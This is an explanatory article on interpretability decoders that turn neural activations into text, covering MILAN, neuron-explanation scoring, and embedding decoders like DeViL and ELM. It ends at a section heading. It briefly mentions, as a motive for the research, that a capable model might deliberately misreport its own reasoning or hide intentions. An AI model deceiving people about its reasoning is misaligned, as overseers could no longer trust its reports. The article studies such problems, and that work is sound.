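# Learned decoders that turn neural activations into text, from neuron descriptions to activation oracles

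## Turning a network's internal activity into text

A learned activation-to-text decoder is a neural network trained to describe in ordinary language what another neural network's internal activity represents. The network being described is called the subject model. As it processes an input, it computes many intermediate numbers, called activations, which determine its output but can't be read directly. A decoder takes some of these activations and produces a phrase, a paragraph or an answer to a question about them. Work on these decoders runs from MILAN (2022), which describes single neurons in image-processing networks, through LatentQA (2024), which trains a decoder on questions and answers, to activation oracles (2025), which are decoders each trained on many kinds of task.

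Much of the interest comes from AI safety. A model can behave well in every test for reasons that its outputs do not reveal. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists hidden intentions among the reasons to examine a model's internals.

### One sentence through a language model

In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist fed GPT-2 a passage containing the sentence "We train GPT-3, an autoregressive language model with 175 billion parameters." GPT-2 is an older and much smaller language model from OpenAI. The figures here are for the version in that post, which has about 1.5 billion parameters.

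A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, the units of the model's vocabulary. GPT-2 has 50,257 of them, mostly common words or pieces of words, so "autoregressive" becomes "aut" and "oregressive". The model replaces each token with a vector, here a list of 1,600 numbers, and passes it through 48 layers, each of which returns another list of 1,600 numbers. After the last layer, one more multiplication turns the vector at each position into 50,257 scores, which the model converts into probabilities for the next token. At the position of "175", a good model should give "billion" a high probability.

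An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer for one position. The activation at "175" after the twentieth layer is a list of 1,600 numbers, which would be different if the sentence had opened differently. Across all 48 layers, the activations at "175" contain 76,800 numbers, and those for the whole sentence contain more than a million.

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, and each layer of a transformer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions, which is how the vector at "175" can come to reflect the words "language model with" in front of it. The other part, the multilayer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector that is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call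 this running vector the residual stream. Leaving out some rescaling, its value after layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

where $a_\ell$ is the output of the attention part and $m_\ell$ the output of the MLP. By the end of GPT-2 the vector at "175" is therefore its starting value plus 96 additions. Most of the decoders for language models work on residual-stream activations, since every layer's contribution passes through this one channel.

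Neurons sit inside the MLP. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a simple nonlinear function. The output is a single number, which is high for some inputs and near zero for others. A typical MLP has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, so GPT-2 has 6,400 neurons per layer and 307,200 in total.

The individual numbers in the residual stream are hard to interpret. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole stream, adjust the weight matrices to match, and have a model that behaves identically, so there is no reason to expect the 412th number to mean anything by itself. Halfway through a 50-layer transformer, by their count, the stream also carries the output of a hundred times as many neurons as it has dimensions. Neurons are also hard to describe, though they seem more promising because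 each one is a definite component that either responds to an input or does not. Many respond strongly to several seemingly unrelated concepts, a property called polysemanticity, and a one-line description of such a neuron will be wrong about part of what it does.

### What the earlier tools return

The simplest tool is the probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect one property. To test whether the activation at "175" encodes that the text is about computing, a researcher collects passages that are and are not about computing, labels them, runs them through the subject model, and fits weights that separate the two groups of activations. For a new activation $h$, a linear probe computes $Wh + b$ and converts the result into a score, such as a 93% probability of "computing". The score does not reveal anything else the activation may encode, such as that the sentence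 is boastful. The Bau Lab, an interpretability research group, notes that each probe needs its own set of labels fixed beforehand.

A high probe score shows that the information is recoverable from the activation, but not that later layers use it. When the property of interest is known and labelled examples exist, Barez and colleagues regard a probe as a more direct tool than the exploratory methods. Using a decoder that cannot beat a probe at detecting that property needs justification.

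The logit lens needs no labels. It takes an activation from the middle of GPT-2 and applies the multiplication that normally follows the last layer, as if the computation had stopped there. This ranks all 50,257 tokens, though people mostly look at the top one. In nostalgebraist's plots, the top token after "We train GPT-3, an aut" is "oreceptor" at one stage and becomes the correct "oregressive" in later layers. After "model with 175", it is "million" in some layers before settling on a comma. The intermediate tokens are wrong but sensible, which suggests that the model forms a rough prediction early and refines it.

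The lens gives only a next-token prediction, though, and an activation may contain much more. According to the post itself, the lens shows only some of what is there. The lens often produces nonsense for early layers, partly because their vectors are not in the form that the final multiplication requires. A later variant, the tuned lens, reduces this mismatch by training a correction for each layer, but its output is still a ranking of tokens. Barez and colleagues, discussing another related method, give the example of "photoperiodism", which may split into several tokens. If only "photo" appears, a reader can't tell whether the activation concerned plants and daylight or a camera.

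Sparse autoencoders, or SAEs, avoid both the fixed question and the fixed list of tokens. An SAE is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few directions out of a large learned dictionary. In symbols, $h \approx Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions, called features, and $z$ is a list of strengths, nearly all of them zero. In its standard form, training minimises

$$\lVert h - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

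The first term penalises poor reconstruction of the activation, and the second penalises using many features at once; $\lambda$ sets the balance between them. Researchers hope that each feature, unlike most neurons, will represent a single concept.

The great attraction of an SAE is that nobody has to specify which concepts it should find. But its output for "175" would be a handful of unnamed features, each given as an index number and a strength. Someone has to look up the texts on which each feature is most active and work out what they have in common. With a dictionary eight times the size of the residual stream, a common choice, one layer of GPT-2 would have 12,800 features to label. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which introduces one of the recent decoders, explains that the decoder was built partly because the outputs of SAEs and similar tools are still complex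 objects that trained researchers must interpret.

With each of these tools, a person has to supply the words at some stage. Researchers choose the property a probe will measure before they use it, and they label an SAE's features after training it. The logit lens produces words and word fragments, but these come from a vocabulary built for predicting text, so the reader has to guess what "million" is evidence of.

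### A trained network that writes the description

A learned decoder generates the text itself. It takes activity from the subject model as input and is trained on examples that pair a piece of activity with a suitable text. If the training works, the decoder can also describe activity that was not in its training examples. Given the activation at "175", it might return "a statement about the size of a language model", or answer "technical" to a question about the tone of the passage, even though nobody built a detector for tone. Whoever assembles the training examples still decides what sort of thing the decoder learns to mention.

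Two neighbouring methods also produce sentences about a model's internals, and both are easy to mistake for this one.

One way to get a description of a network's internal activity is to ask the subject model about itself. This requires only a follow-up question in an ordinary chat, with no access to the activations. But the model was trained to write plausible text, so its account of its own reasoning may be plausible without being true. Barez and colleagues list several ways such self-reports fail, including invented explanations, contradictory answers to slightly different wordings of the same question, and possibly deliberate misreporting by a capable model. A decoder instead takes the activations as input and is trained to describe them. Many decoders start as a copy of the subject model, which makes the distinction less clear, but Barez and colleagues still count them as separate models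 because the further training changes only the copy.

The other related method is to show a strong off-the-shelf language model examples of what activates a neuron and ask for a summary. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) did this at OpenAI for every neuron in GPT-2, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. They gave GPT-4 texts on which a neuron was active, and it wrote a short explanation. One example, quoted in The Decoder's news report *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*, is "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". A language model then used the explanation alone to predict how active the neuron would be on each token of a text, and the explanation was scored on how well the predictions matched the real activity.

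According to OpenAI's announcement, the vast majority of the explanations scored poorly. Just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, and most of those neurons were not very interesting. Scores rose with the capability of the explainer. GPT-4 was never trained to interpret neural activity and never received an activation vector as input. It worked from text and a record of where in the text the neuron was active. Any careful reader could have done the same, and human readers did somewhat better.

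Most decoders for language models come from fine-tuning, which means further training a model that already writes fluently on a smaller set of purpose-made examples. The usual way to do this with less compute is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights, trains two thin matrices, and adds their product to one of the model's large matrices. For a 1,600 by 1,600 matrix, a rank-8 pair has 25,600 trainable numbers, compared with 2.56 million in the original. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) needed only 10 hours on one high-end chip to train a decoder for a model with eight billion parameters.

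### Four respects in which the decoders differ

The decoders of the past few years look quite different on the surface, so it helps to ask the same four questions about each.

Some decoders receive a summary of how one neuron responds across thousands of inputs, and their descriptions are general claims about that part of the network. Others receive one or more activations from a single input. A description of the activation at "175", for example, concerns one moment in the network's processing of one sentence.

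The hardest of the four questions is where the labels come from. Anyone can label a photograph of a dog, but no one can look at the 1,600 numbers in an activation and write down the correct caption. Every system therefore needs a substitute, usually a fact about the input. The researcher knows what text produced the activation, and so knows something that the activation probably encodes, though it may not. Labels of this kind also let a decoder score well by reconstructing the input text and answering from that, without picking up anything the subject model did with the text. Barez and colleagues report that recent studies find this failure to be severe and widespread.

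The decoder's output may be a short phrase, an answer to a question, or several paragraphs. Longer and less constrained outputs can convey more, but they also contain more claims that could be false.

Descriptions also need to be checked, because a fluent one can be wrong. Anthropic reports that its decoder sometimes invents details of the input, in one case a phrase about wearing a white jacket that appeared nowhere in the text. Such errors are easy to catch by comparing the description with the input, but a claim about the model's reasoning can't be checked this way. For descriptions of neurons, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposes two tests of differing strictness. The observational test checks whether the neuron is active on all the inputs that refer to the concept in its description, and on no others. The interventional test checks a causal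 claim, that the concept influences the model's behavior through that neuron. A neuron may pass the observational test while its function remains unclear. For example, OpenAI notes that a neuron that is active on full stops might be preparing a capital letter for the next word or counting sentences.

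## MILAN: describing a neuron from the images that excite it

Before anyone trained a network to write descriptions of neurons, researchers chose the descriptions from a list. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) did this for convolutional networks, then the standard design for image recognition. A neuron in such a network is a small filter that the network applies at every location in the image, so it produces a grid of activations that shows where in the image the neuron responded.

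Bau and colleagues merged five existing image collections into one dataset, called Broden, whose labels mark the pixels belonging to each of more than a thousand concepts. These include objects, parts of objects, scenes, materials, textures and colors. For each neuron they kept only the locations where its activation was in its top 0.5%. They then compared that region, $M$, with the region $L_c$ that carries the label $c$, over the whole dataset:

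$$\mathrm{IoU}_c = \frac{\sum |M \cap L_c|}{\sum |M \cup L_c|}$$

This ratio, the intersection over union, is 1 if the neuron responds to exactly the labelled pixels and 0 if the two regions never overlap. For example, suppose a neuron's region covers 1,000 pixels, the label "lamp" covers 3,000, and 400 pixels belong to both. The union is 3,600 pixels, so the score is about 0.11. The neuron takes the name of its highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

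To check the names, Bau and colleagues showed paid raters the 15 image patches that most activated a neuron and asked whether the name fitted most of them. They counted only neurons that people could interpret. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, raters accepted 71% of the automatic names and 91% of the names people wrote. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic names and 82% of the human ones.

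The same paper tests whether single neurons are worth naming. Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation to the 256 outputs of AlexNet's last convolutional layer. The rest of the network can undo such a rotation exactly, so no information is lost, but the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. In this network, a neuron is therefore a better thing to label than an arbitrary direction. The argument from Elhage and colleagues about rotating a transformer's residual stream implies that the individual numbers in the stream have no such advantage.

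The list of concepts limits the method. As Bau and colleagues acknowledge, a neuron that responds to a sensible concept will score badly if Broden has no label for it.

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, described neurons by joining concepts from the same list with AND, OR and NOT. They couldn't try every formula, so they used beam search, building formulas one concept at a time and keeping the ten best at each step. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that this method may miss the best formula. On the last layer of a scene classifier, the average score rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. One neuron that Network Dissection would name "bullring" turned out to respond to sports fields in general, though not to football fields, and its score rose from 0.05 to 0.17.

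Longer formulas also made it easier to see which neurons mix unrelated things. Mu and Andreas inspected 128 neurons along with their formulas and judged that 31% were polysemantic, while the other 69% had learned some meaningful combination. Some of the meaningful neurons still had odd formulas. One neuron with the formula "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape" detects vertical rails. Broden has no label for vertical rails, so the formula lists three things that have them.

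*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022) drops the list and introduces MILAN (mutual-information-guided linguistic annotation of neurons), which describes a neuron with a phrase in ordinary English. The paper's opening example is a neuron that responds to patches of grass near animals but not to grass without them. The phrase "grass near animals" describes this neuron, but a formula over pixels has trouble doing so because "grass AND animal" selects pixels that are both at once.

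### From fifteen images to a phrase

MILAN starts by replacing the neuron with a set of pictures. In principle the exemplar set of neuron $i$ contains every input on which its activation exceeds a threshold:

$$E_i = \{x : f_i(x) > \eta_i\}$$

That set is far too large to use, so Hernandez and colleagues keep the 15 images that activate the neuron most. Each image has a mask that highlights the regions where the neuron's activation exceeds its 99th percentile.

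To supply MILAN with correct descriptions, Hernandez and colleagues collected their own dataset, MILANNOTATIONS. Captions in ordinary datasets describe the whole scene in one photograph, but MILAN has to describe what the highlighted parts of 15 photographs have in common. For each of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, three workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw the neuron's exemplar set and summarised the highlighted regions in a sentence. The models covered image classifiers, image generators (BigGAN) and a vision transformer (DINO).

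Each annotation took about 30 seconds and paid $0.08, so wages for all 60,000 came to roughly $5,000. The captions include "whiskers of animals and flowers", "lines radiating out from a common nucleus" and "objects that are in pairs". A fixed vocabulary of objects and textures would not contain the last one.

Two models are trained on these captions. The first, a captioner, estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person shown the exemplar set $E$ would write the description $d$. It adapts an older system for captioning single photographs. A separate image classifier, whose weights stay fixed, turns each of the 15 images into a vector, using features from five depths to capture both fine texture and whole objects. The mask restricts these features to the highlighted region. A small recurrent network then generates a description of up to 15 words, recomputing the weight on each image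 at each word.

The other model is a small language model trained only on the text of the captions. It estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ whichever neuron they were describing.

The captioner alone tends to prefer safe phrases. A caption such as "objects" is likely for almost any set of images, which is exactly why it is uninformative. Hernandez and colleagues wanted descriptions with high pointwise mutual information, $\log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$, which is large when a description is much more likely for these images than in general. Used at full strength, though, the second term also penalises common words like "the" and produces broken English. They therefore gave it a weight of 0.2:

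$$\text{score}(d) = \log p(d \mid E) - 0.2 \log p(d)$$

MILAN uses beam search to collect 50 candidates that the captioner rates as likely, computes this score for each, and returns the highest.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the images show water splashing and two of the candidates are "objects" and "splashes of water". The generic caption has a log-probability of −2.0 both given the images and in general, so its score is −2.0 + 0.4 = −1.6. The specific one has −2.6 given the images and −8.0 in general, so its score is −2.6 + 1.6 = −1.0. MILAN therefore chooses "splashes of water", whereas the captioner alone would have returned "objects".

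The weight on the second term also affects the ranking. With a weight of 1, a garbled candidate such as "water splash wet droplet", with log-probabilities of −7.0 and −16.0, would score 9.0 and beat "splashes of water", at 5.4. With a weight of 0.2, it would score −3.8 and come last.

### How well the descriptions match human ones

Hernandez and colleagues tested MILAN by leaving one network out of the training data, describing its neurons, and comparing the descriptions with the human captions. They measured similarity with BERTScore, which compares two texts using a language model's representations of their words. Synonyms therefore raise the score, and identical texts score 1. The networks differ in design (AlexNet or the much deeper ResNet152) and in training data (photographs of objects from ImageNet or scenes from Places365).

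| Held-out network | Compositional Explanations | Network Dissection | MILAN without the $p(d)$ term | MILAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, ImageNet | .01 | .24 | .34 | .38 |
| AlexNet, Places365 | .02 | .21 | .31 | .37 |
| ResNet152, ImageNet | .01 | .25 | .27 | .35 |
| ResNet152, Places365 | .03 | .22 | .30 | .31 |

MILAN scores highest on all four networks. The $p(d)$ term helps everywhere, although on the last network it adds only .01.

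Compositional Explanations has a far lower BERTScore than Network Dissection, even though its formulas overlap better with neurons' active regions than single labels do. Hernandez and colleagues attribute the low score partly to its smaller vocabulary and partly to the complicated formulas it tends to produce. It also seems likely that logical formulas don't resemble what Mechanical Turk workers write. BERTScore measures that resemblance, not how well the text predicts the neuron.

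A score of .38 is higher than the annotators' average agreement with one another, which was .25 on AlexNet trained on ImageNet and .17 on ResNet152 trained on Places365. MILAN may score higher because its descriptions are shorter and less varied, and a short, typical phrase can be closer to three differing captions than those captions are to each other. On held-out neurons, MILAN's descriptions averaged 2.7 words and drew on about 1,000 different words, compared with 4.5 and 4,600 for people's descriptions.

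The transfer tests measured how well MILAN describes neurons from kinds of network that were missing from its training data. Trained only on neurons from convolutional networks, it scored .34 on the vision transformer. Trained on ImageNet models and tested on Places365 models, it scored .30, and the reverse gave .33. It scored lowest, at .27, when trained on image generators and tested on classifiers. Scores on new neurons from a network already in the training data ranged from .28 to .52, so a new architecture lowers the score less than one might expect.

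Some of MILAN's descriptions are wrong or incomplete but read as fluently as the correct ones. It described one AlexNet neuron as "noodle dishes", where a person described yellow and green animals, food, instruments and objects. It described a neuron that responded to sea life as "similar color patterns". For a neuron whose highlighted regions showed the crowd at sporting events, it wrote "athletes", who were in the rest of the picture. For a neuron that responds to dog faces and cupcakes, it mentioned only the dogs.

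In *CoSy*, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection to using human captions as the standard. Annotators describe the images that most activate a neuron, so a description can agree with theirs and fit those images without fitting the neuron. They propose testing the description on new images instead. A text-to-image model generates pictures of what the description mentions, and the test measures how often the neuron responds more strongly to these than to control photographs. On output neurons of the classifier ResNet18, whose correct labels are known, the correct label scored 0.98 on average and a random one 0.47, close to the 0.5 expected by chance.

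Hernandez and colleagues call the captions test a sanity check and argue that the real test of such a tool is whether people can use its output.

### Analysing, auditing and editing a network

They tried three such uses. In the first, they used MILAN to describe every neuron in a ResNet18 classifier and sorted the neurons by properties of the descriptions, such as the number of adjectives. They then deleted neurons in that order, 2% at a time, and tracked the classifier's accuracy. Accuracy fell much faster than with random deletion when they deleted neurons whose descriptions had many adjectives or prepositions, and more slowly when they deleted neurons whose descriptions joined very dissimilar words.

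The effect of deleting a neuron may depend as much on its layer as on what it represents, so the results don't establish that attributes and spatial relations matter more to the network than objects do. The adjective neurons are most common in early layers, and the dissimilar-word neurons are most common in late ones. Damage to an early layer affects everything after it, and the random deletions don't control for that.

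A follow-up on one of the mixed neurons is more convincing. MILAN's description mentioned both animals and vehicles, which alone was enough to suggest a way to fool the network. When Hernandez and colleagues pasted a military vehicle into an unrelated photograph, the classifier labelled the result an amphibian.

The privacy audit used a version of ImageNet in which all faces had been blurred, in the hope that models trained on it would learn less about individual people. Hernandez and colleagues took 12 classifiers trained on the blurred images and their counterparts trained on the originals, and used MILAN to describe the same neurons in both. They then inspected by hand every neuron whose description contained "face", "head", "nose", "eyes" or "mouth". They found 213 face-selective neurons in the ordinary models and 142 in those trained on blurred images.

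Blurring therefore reduced the number by a third, and some of the remaining neurons appeared to respond preferentially to women's faces or to Asian faces. Inspecting the neurons by hand guards against false positives but doesn't catch face neurons that MILAN described in other words, so both counts are probably too low.

The editing experiment used a classifier built with a known flaw. It learned ten classes from 1,000 images each, and half of the images had the correct class name printed in the corner. In the test images, the printed class name was random and usually wrong. Accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% on images without the misleading text, so the classifier had learned to use the printed class names.

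MILAN's descriptions contained "text", "word" or "letter" for 300 of the 1,024 neurons examined. Hernandez and colleagues deleted these one at a time, starting with those that mattered least to accuracy on ordinary validation images. Deleting 13 of them raised accuracy on the misleading images by 4.9 percentage points. When they ranked neurons the same way but ignored the descriptions, deletion raised accuracy by less than one point, which is good evidence that the improvement came from using the descriptions to choose neurons.

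The improvement recovers a bit under half of the accuracy lost to the misleading text. It also depends on how many neurons are deleted, which the researchers chose by looking at the test results. If they had used only the validation images, they would have deleted eight neurons and gained 3.1 points.

This experiment is the paper's best evidence that the descriptions capture what neurons do in the network. The experimenters chose neurons by their descriptions, removed them, and saw the network's behavior change in the predicted direction. Agreement with human captions is weaker evidence, because it would be just as high if a neuron had no effect on that behavior.

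### What reaches the captioner

MILAN's captioner takes 15 images and 15 masks as input and processes them with its own image classifier. It never receives an activation vector from the subject model, which affects the text only by determining which images are in the set and which regions are highlighted.

Because MILAN's captioner works only from highlighted images, it can describe neurons in a classifier, an image generator or a transformer. But two neurons with the same top 15 highlighted images get the same description, even if the network uses their outputs differently. And since these images summarise a neuron over a whole dataset, MILAN cannot describe what a network represents while it processes one particular image. That requires a describing model that takes the internal vector itself as input, as in systems such as DeViL.

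Relying on top images is also a problem because a neuron is active to some degree on many inputs, and the 15 extreme cases may be unlike the rest. Oikarinen and Weng (2024) criticise most neuron-description methods, including MILAN, for explaining only the highest activations. Hernandez and colleagues acknowledge that MILAN's output is a partial and potentially noisy account of what a neuron does.

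### From images to text

The same method works on language models with little change. The exemplars become passages of text, and the masks become marks on the tokens where the neuron was active. The field changed because, by 2023, general-purpose language models could read such passages and describe what they had in common, without a captioning dataset or training for the task. OpenAI used GPT-4 this way to explain the neurons of GPT-2. It hoped to automate part of alignment research, and eventually to detect problems such as dishonesty in its largest models.

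OpenAI had 307,200 neurons to describe, too many to collect human captions for comparison, so it tested explanations by simulation. A model uses only the explanation to predict the neuron's activity, giving each token a value from 0 to 10. The score is the correlation between these values and the real ones.

Another example, again with invented numbers, uses the explanation "movies, characters, and entertainment" and the passage "We watched the movie yesterday". If the simulated values for the five words are 0, 2, 0, 9, 0 and the real values are 0, 1, 0, 8, 1, the correlation is 0.98. With the explanation "verbs of perception", the simulated values might be 0, 9, 0, 1, 0, and the correlation drops to about −0.06. In practice the calculation pools many passages.

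This is a clear improvement on comparing captions, because the explanation has to predict the neuron's activations. The average score in OpenAI's study was only about 0.15, and even a high score can mislead. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* showed this with a sample of 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8.

For the observational test, *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* used new sentences that should activate each neuron if its explanation were right. The neurons responded to 64% of these sentences, and the explanations covered only 50% of the cases in which the neurons were active. Explanations paired with random neurons did far worse, so GPT-4's explanations did capture something about their neurons. Among these high-scoring explanations, however, those with higher simulation scores did not do better on the test.

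OpenAI's scoring can miss errors in an explanation because of the passages it uses. Each explanation was scored on ten passages, five with the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000" and its explanation is "the years 2000 and 2001". The error shows up only if "2001" appears in one of the random passages. If 1% of passages contain it, the chance is $1 - 0.99^5$, or about 5%. So the explanation will usually get a perfect score despite being wrong about half of what it covers.

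The explanations did worse on the interventional test. One task gives GPT-2 a prompt such as "The year after 2023 is" and replaces the value of a supposed "years" neuron with the value it has for a different year. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change accordingly. The test gave no evidence that the neurons played the causal role their explanations suggested. Individual neurons may be too small a unit for this, since a language model can spread a concept over many of them. Still, the result means that a good explanation in OpenAI's sense is not yet a guide to how the model works.

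### Training the describer on its own best guesses

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) returned to using a trained describer and described all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's eight-billion-parameter chat model. They worked at Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for inspecting AI systems. Sarah Schwettmann is an author of both this work and MILAN.

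Neurons in this model can take positive or negative values, so each neuron gets a set of exemplars and a description for each sign. One neuron, for example, is strongly positive on phrases like "east coast" and strongly negative on places in the Pacific Northwest. The exemplars are passages from real chats and web pages. Choi and colleagues put brackets around the most active tokens and left the rest of the text intact. This gave better descriptions than OpenAI's format, which listed each token next to its activation.

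The main idea was to generate many descriptions and keep the best. For one neuron, five attempts by the language model included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. The first description sounds reasonable but predicts almost nothing. The average best score rises with the number of attempts, but each additional attempt adds less.

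Choi and colleagues generated 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons with GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model from OpenAI, and fine-tuned the same model on the best ones. With 50 attempts, the fine-tuned model did as well as the original would have with about 150. For the full database, they sampled 25 descriptions per exemplar set from the fine-tuned model and kept the best. They then used descriptions of 8,000 neurons to fine-tune a copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did slightly better than the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini. This describer was a version of the subject model, but its input was still passages of text, not activations.

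MILAN learned from captions that people wrote, while Transluce's later describer learned from machine-written descriptions that had passed a test against the neuron's real activity. Making more labels therefore required only more computing. The whole database cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

Choi and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the simulator because scoring this many candidates with a large prompted model would have been too slow. They trained it to predict a neuron's activity on each token from a description. Each score used 20 passages with the neuron's highest activations and five random ones, none of which were in the describer's input.

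On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions averaged 0.61 and those of a human expert 0.55. The expert, one of the authors, could also see the simulator's scores and revise, but tried about three descriptions per neuron, compared with 25 for the automatic method. The simulator had been trained on machine-written descriptions, so it might have scored them too highly. Choi and colleagues checked this with a larger Llama model that had no such training. Both averages fell, but the automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 compared with 0.34. This suggests that the automatic method is about as good at guessing what the top passages have in common as a careful person who spends a few minutes on each neuron.

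It is weaker evidence of whether either description is right. Four-fifths of the scoring passages are still ones where the neuron is most active, so a description that is too broad can score well. Choi and colleagues list this as a limitation and add that a fine-tuned simulator might learn to reward wording that means little to a human reader.

They wanted the descriptions for a search tool that lets a user look up the neurons active during a puzzling answer and switch off a group of them. In early trials they found neurons whose descriptions were about the Bible but which were active on text with no biblical content. Such a neuron might be polysemantic, or its description might be wrong for its weaker activations. Either way, the description would mislead a user who trusted it. The same describer later became a component of predictive concept decoders, which, unlike the describer, take activations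 as input.

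## Feeding internal vectors to a language model

A language model can take an activation as input because it already works on vectors. It first replaces each token of the prompt with a vector called an embedding, and any vector with the same number of entries can take an embedding's place. But a vector from another network, or even from a later layer of the same one, may be unlike the embedding of any token, and the model may then produce nonsense or a fluent guess.

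In 2023, two groups dealt with this by training a small network to convert the vectors first. Early in 2024, two other groups showed that a language model can often, but not reliably, describe its own activations without any further training.

### Image captions as labels for single vectors

Each layer of a vision network produces a grid of vectors, one for each region of the image. *DeVil* (Dani, Rio-Torto and colleagues, 2023) trains a decoder that takes one of these vectors and describes what the network encodes at that layer and place. A translation network, a 12-layer transformer, turns the vector into ten vectors that begin a prompt for OPT-125M, a small language model from Meta, which then writes a short description. Training changes only the translation network and takes about a day on one high-end chip.

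Captions for individual vectors would have been expensive to collect, so Dani and colleagues trained the translation network on CC3M, a set of three million captioned photographs from the web. Because each caption describes a whole photograph, they averaged each layer's vectors over the entire image and adjusted the network to make the caption more likely. After training, they gave the network a single vector from a single layer.

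To make training more like actual use, the researchers randomly left regions out of the average and layers out of the input, each with probability one half. Without leaving out layers, the translation network never received a single layer on its own during training, and its descriptions from the last layer alone scored 4.7 on CIDEr, a measure of word overlap with human captions. Leaving out layers raised the score to 73.7, and leaving out regions as well raised it to 75.9.

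Because the captions describe the photograph, a translation network could learn that pizzas usually sit on tables and mention a table whenever the vector indicates a pizza. The best evidence that DeViL's text also reflects the image classifier comes from comparing its descriptions of different vectors for the same photograph. In one example, DeViL produced "a plate of food at the table" from a lower layer and "pizza on a wooden table" from the last convolutional layer. Dani and colleagues also compared the descriptions with crops of different sizes around the center of the image. Descriptions from layer 21 of a 50-layer network best matched a 64-by-64-pixel crop, while those from layer 49 best matched the full image.

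DeViL can also map where in an image a network encodes a given word, by computing how likely the language model is to produce that word from each region's vector. On one image containing the written word "pizza", the map highlights the writing when the vectors come from CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, but not when they come from a classifier trained only on labelled objects. This agrees with earlier findings by other researchers that CLIP responds to writing in images.

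Another test used the classifier's output. If a map correctly shows what the classifier relies on, deleting the highlighted pixels should sharply lower the probability of the class, and restoring them should raise it. Grad-CAM, an older method that makes such maps from gradients, did better than DeViL on five of the six measurements. Dani and colleagues reply that gradients contain more information than activations alone. But the result also fits the general point that an activation can encode information the network barely uses.

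They also trained DeViL on MILAN's captions and reported an average BERTScore of .382, compared with .362 for MILAN. ClipCap, an existing captioning system with a similar design, scored .381, so almost none of the improvement on this measure comes from what is new in DeViL. DeViL did clearly better on CIDEr, scoring 33.7 to ClipCap's 25.1. These scores are weak evidence of how well DeViL decodes single vectors, because for this test it received pooled features from a neuron's 15 highlighted images.

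### Vectors from a film recommender

The Embedding Language Model (ELM) describes the vectors that recommender systems use to represent films and viewers, rather than vectors from inside a language model. Tennenholtz, Chow and colleagues built it at Google and presented it in *Demystifying Embedding Spaces using Large Language Models* (2023). A recommender may predict a large audience for a film at a point in this space where no film exists. That film has no plot to look up, so a description has to come from the vector.

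A text encoder produces a vector for each film from plot descriptions and reviews. An adapter, here a small two-layer network, maps this vector into the space of a language model's token embeddings. The language model, a small version of Google's PaLM 2, then receives a prompt in which the adapted vector replaces the film's title.

A larger version of PaLM 2 wrote the training answers from prompts that combined a film's title with one of 24 tasks, such as summarising the plot, writing a negative review or comparing two films. ELM received the same prompts with the vector instead of the title, and learned to produce the same answers. Tennenholtz and colleagues trained the adapter alone for 20,000 steps, then the whole model for another 300,000. Training did not converge without the first stage, presumably because an untrained adapter produces output that the language model can't use.

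A separate model described viewers using vectors that a recommender had learned only from film ratings. The recommender fits a vector to each viewer and each film so that the two together predict the rating. The training label for each viewer was a ten-point profile that PaLM 2 wrote based on five films the viewer liked and five they disliked.

To test the film model, 100 paid raters judged its answers for films outside the training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, task quality was at least 0.74 on 20 of the 24 tasks, but only 0.38 when ELM had to describe the similarities between two films. Tennenholtz and colleagues also used a check that needs no correct answer. They fed ELM's text $o$ back through the text encoder $P$ and measured how close the result was to the original vector $w$:

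$$\mathrm{SC}(o, w) = \cos(P(o), w)$$

This score, called semantic consistency, ranged from 0.77 to 0.96 across the tasks. Because it compares text with a vector, it works equally well for a film that doesn't exist. For vectors halfway between *Forrest Gump* and another film, ELM's descriptions were more consistent than those of GPT-4 and the larger PaLM 2 model, which were given text because they could not take a vector as input.

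A cosine of 0.9 is hard to interpret without the score for a description of the wrong film, since any two texts about films may score fairly high. The larger PaLM 2 model also wrote the labels from the film's title, so they may contain facts that the film's vector does not encode. ELM could score well by identifying the film from its vector and then repeating what PaLM 2 had learned about it in earlier training. This is less of a concern for the viewer vectors, because the viewers are anonymous and the training text would not have included reviews of them.

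Tennenholtz and colleagues checked the written profiles of viewers by testing whether a ranker could use them to predict the viewers' film preferences. Scores rose when the researchers moved the viewers' vectors toward extreme tastes, such as liking almost nothing but funny films. They suspect that extreme tastes are easier to predict, so a high score doesn't always indicate a better description.

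### Inserting an activation at a placeholder

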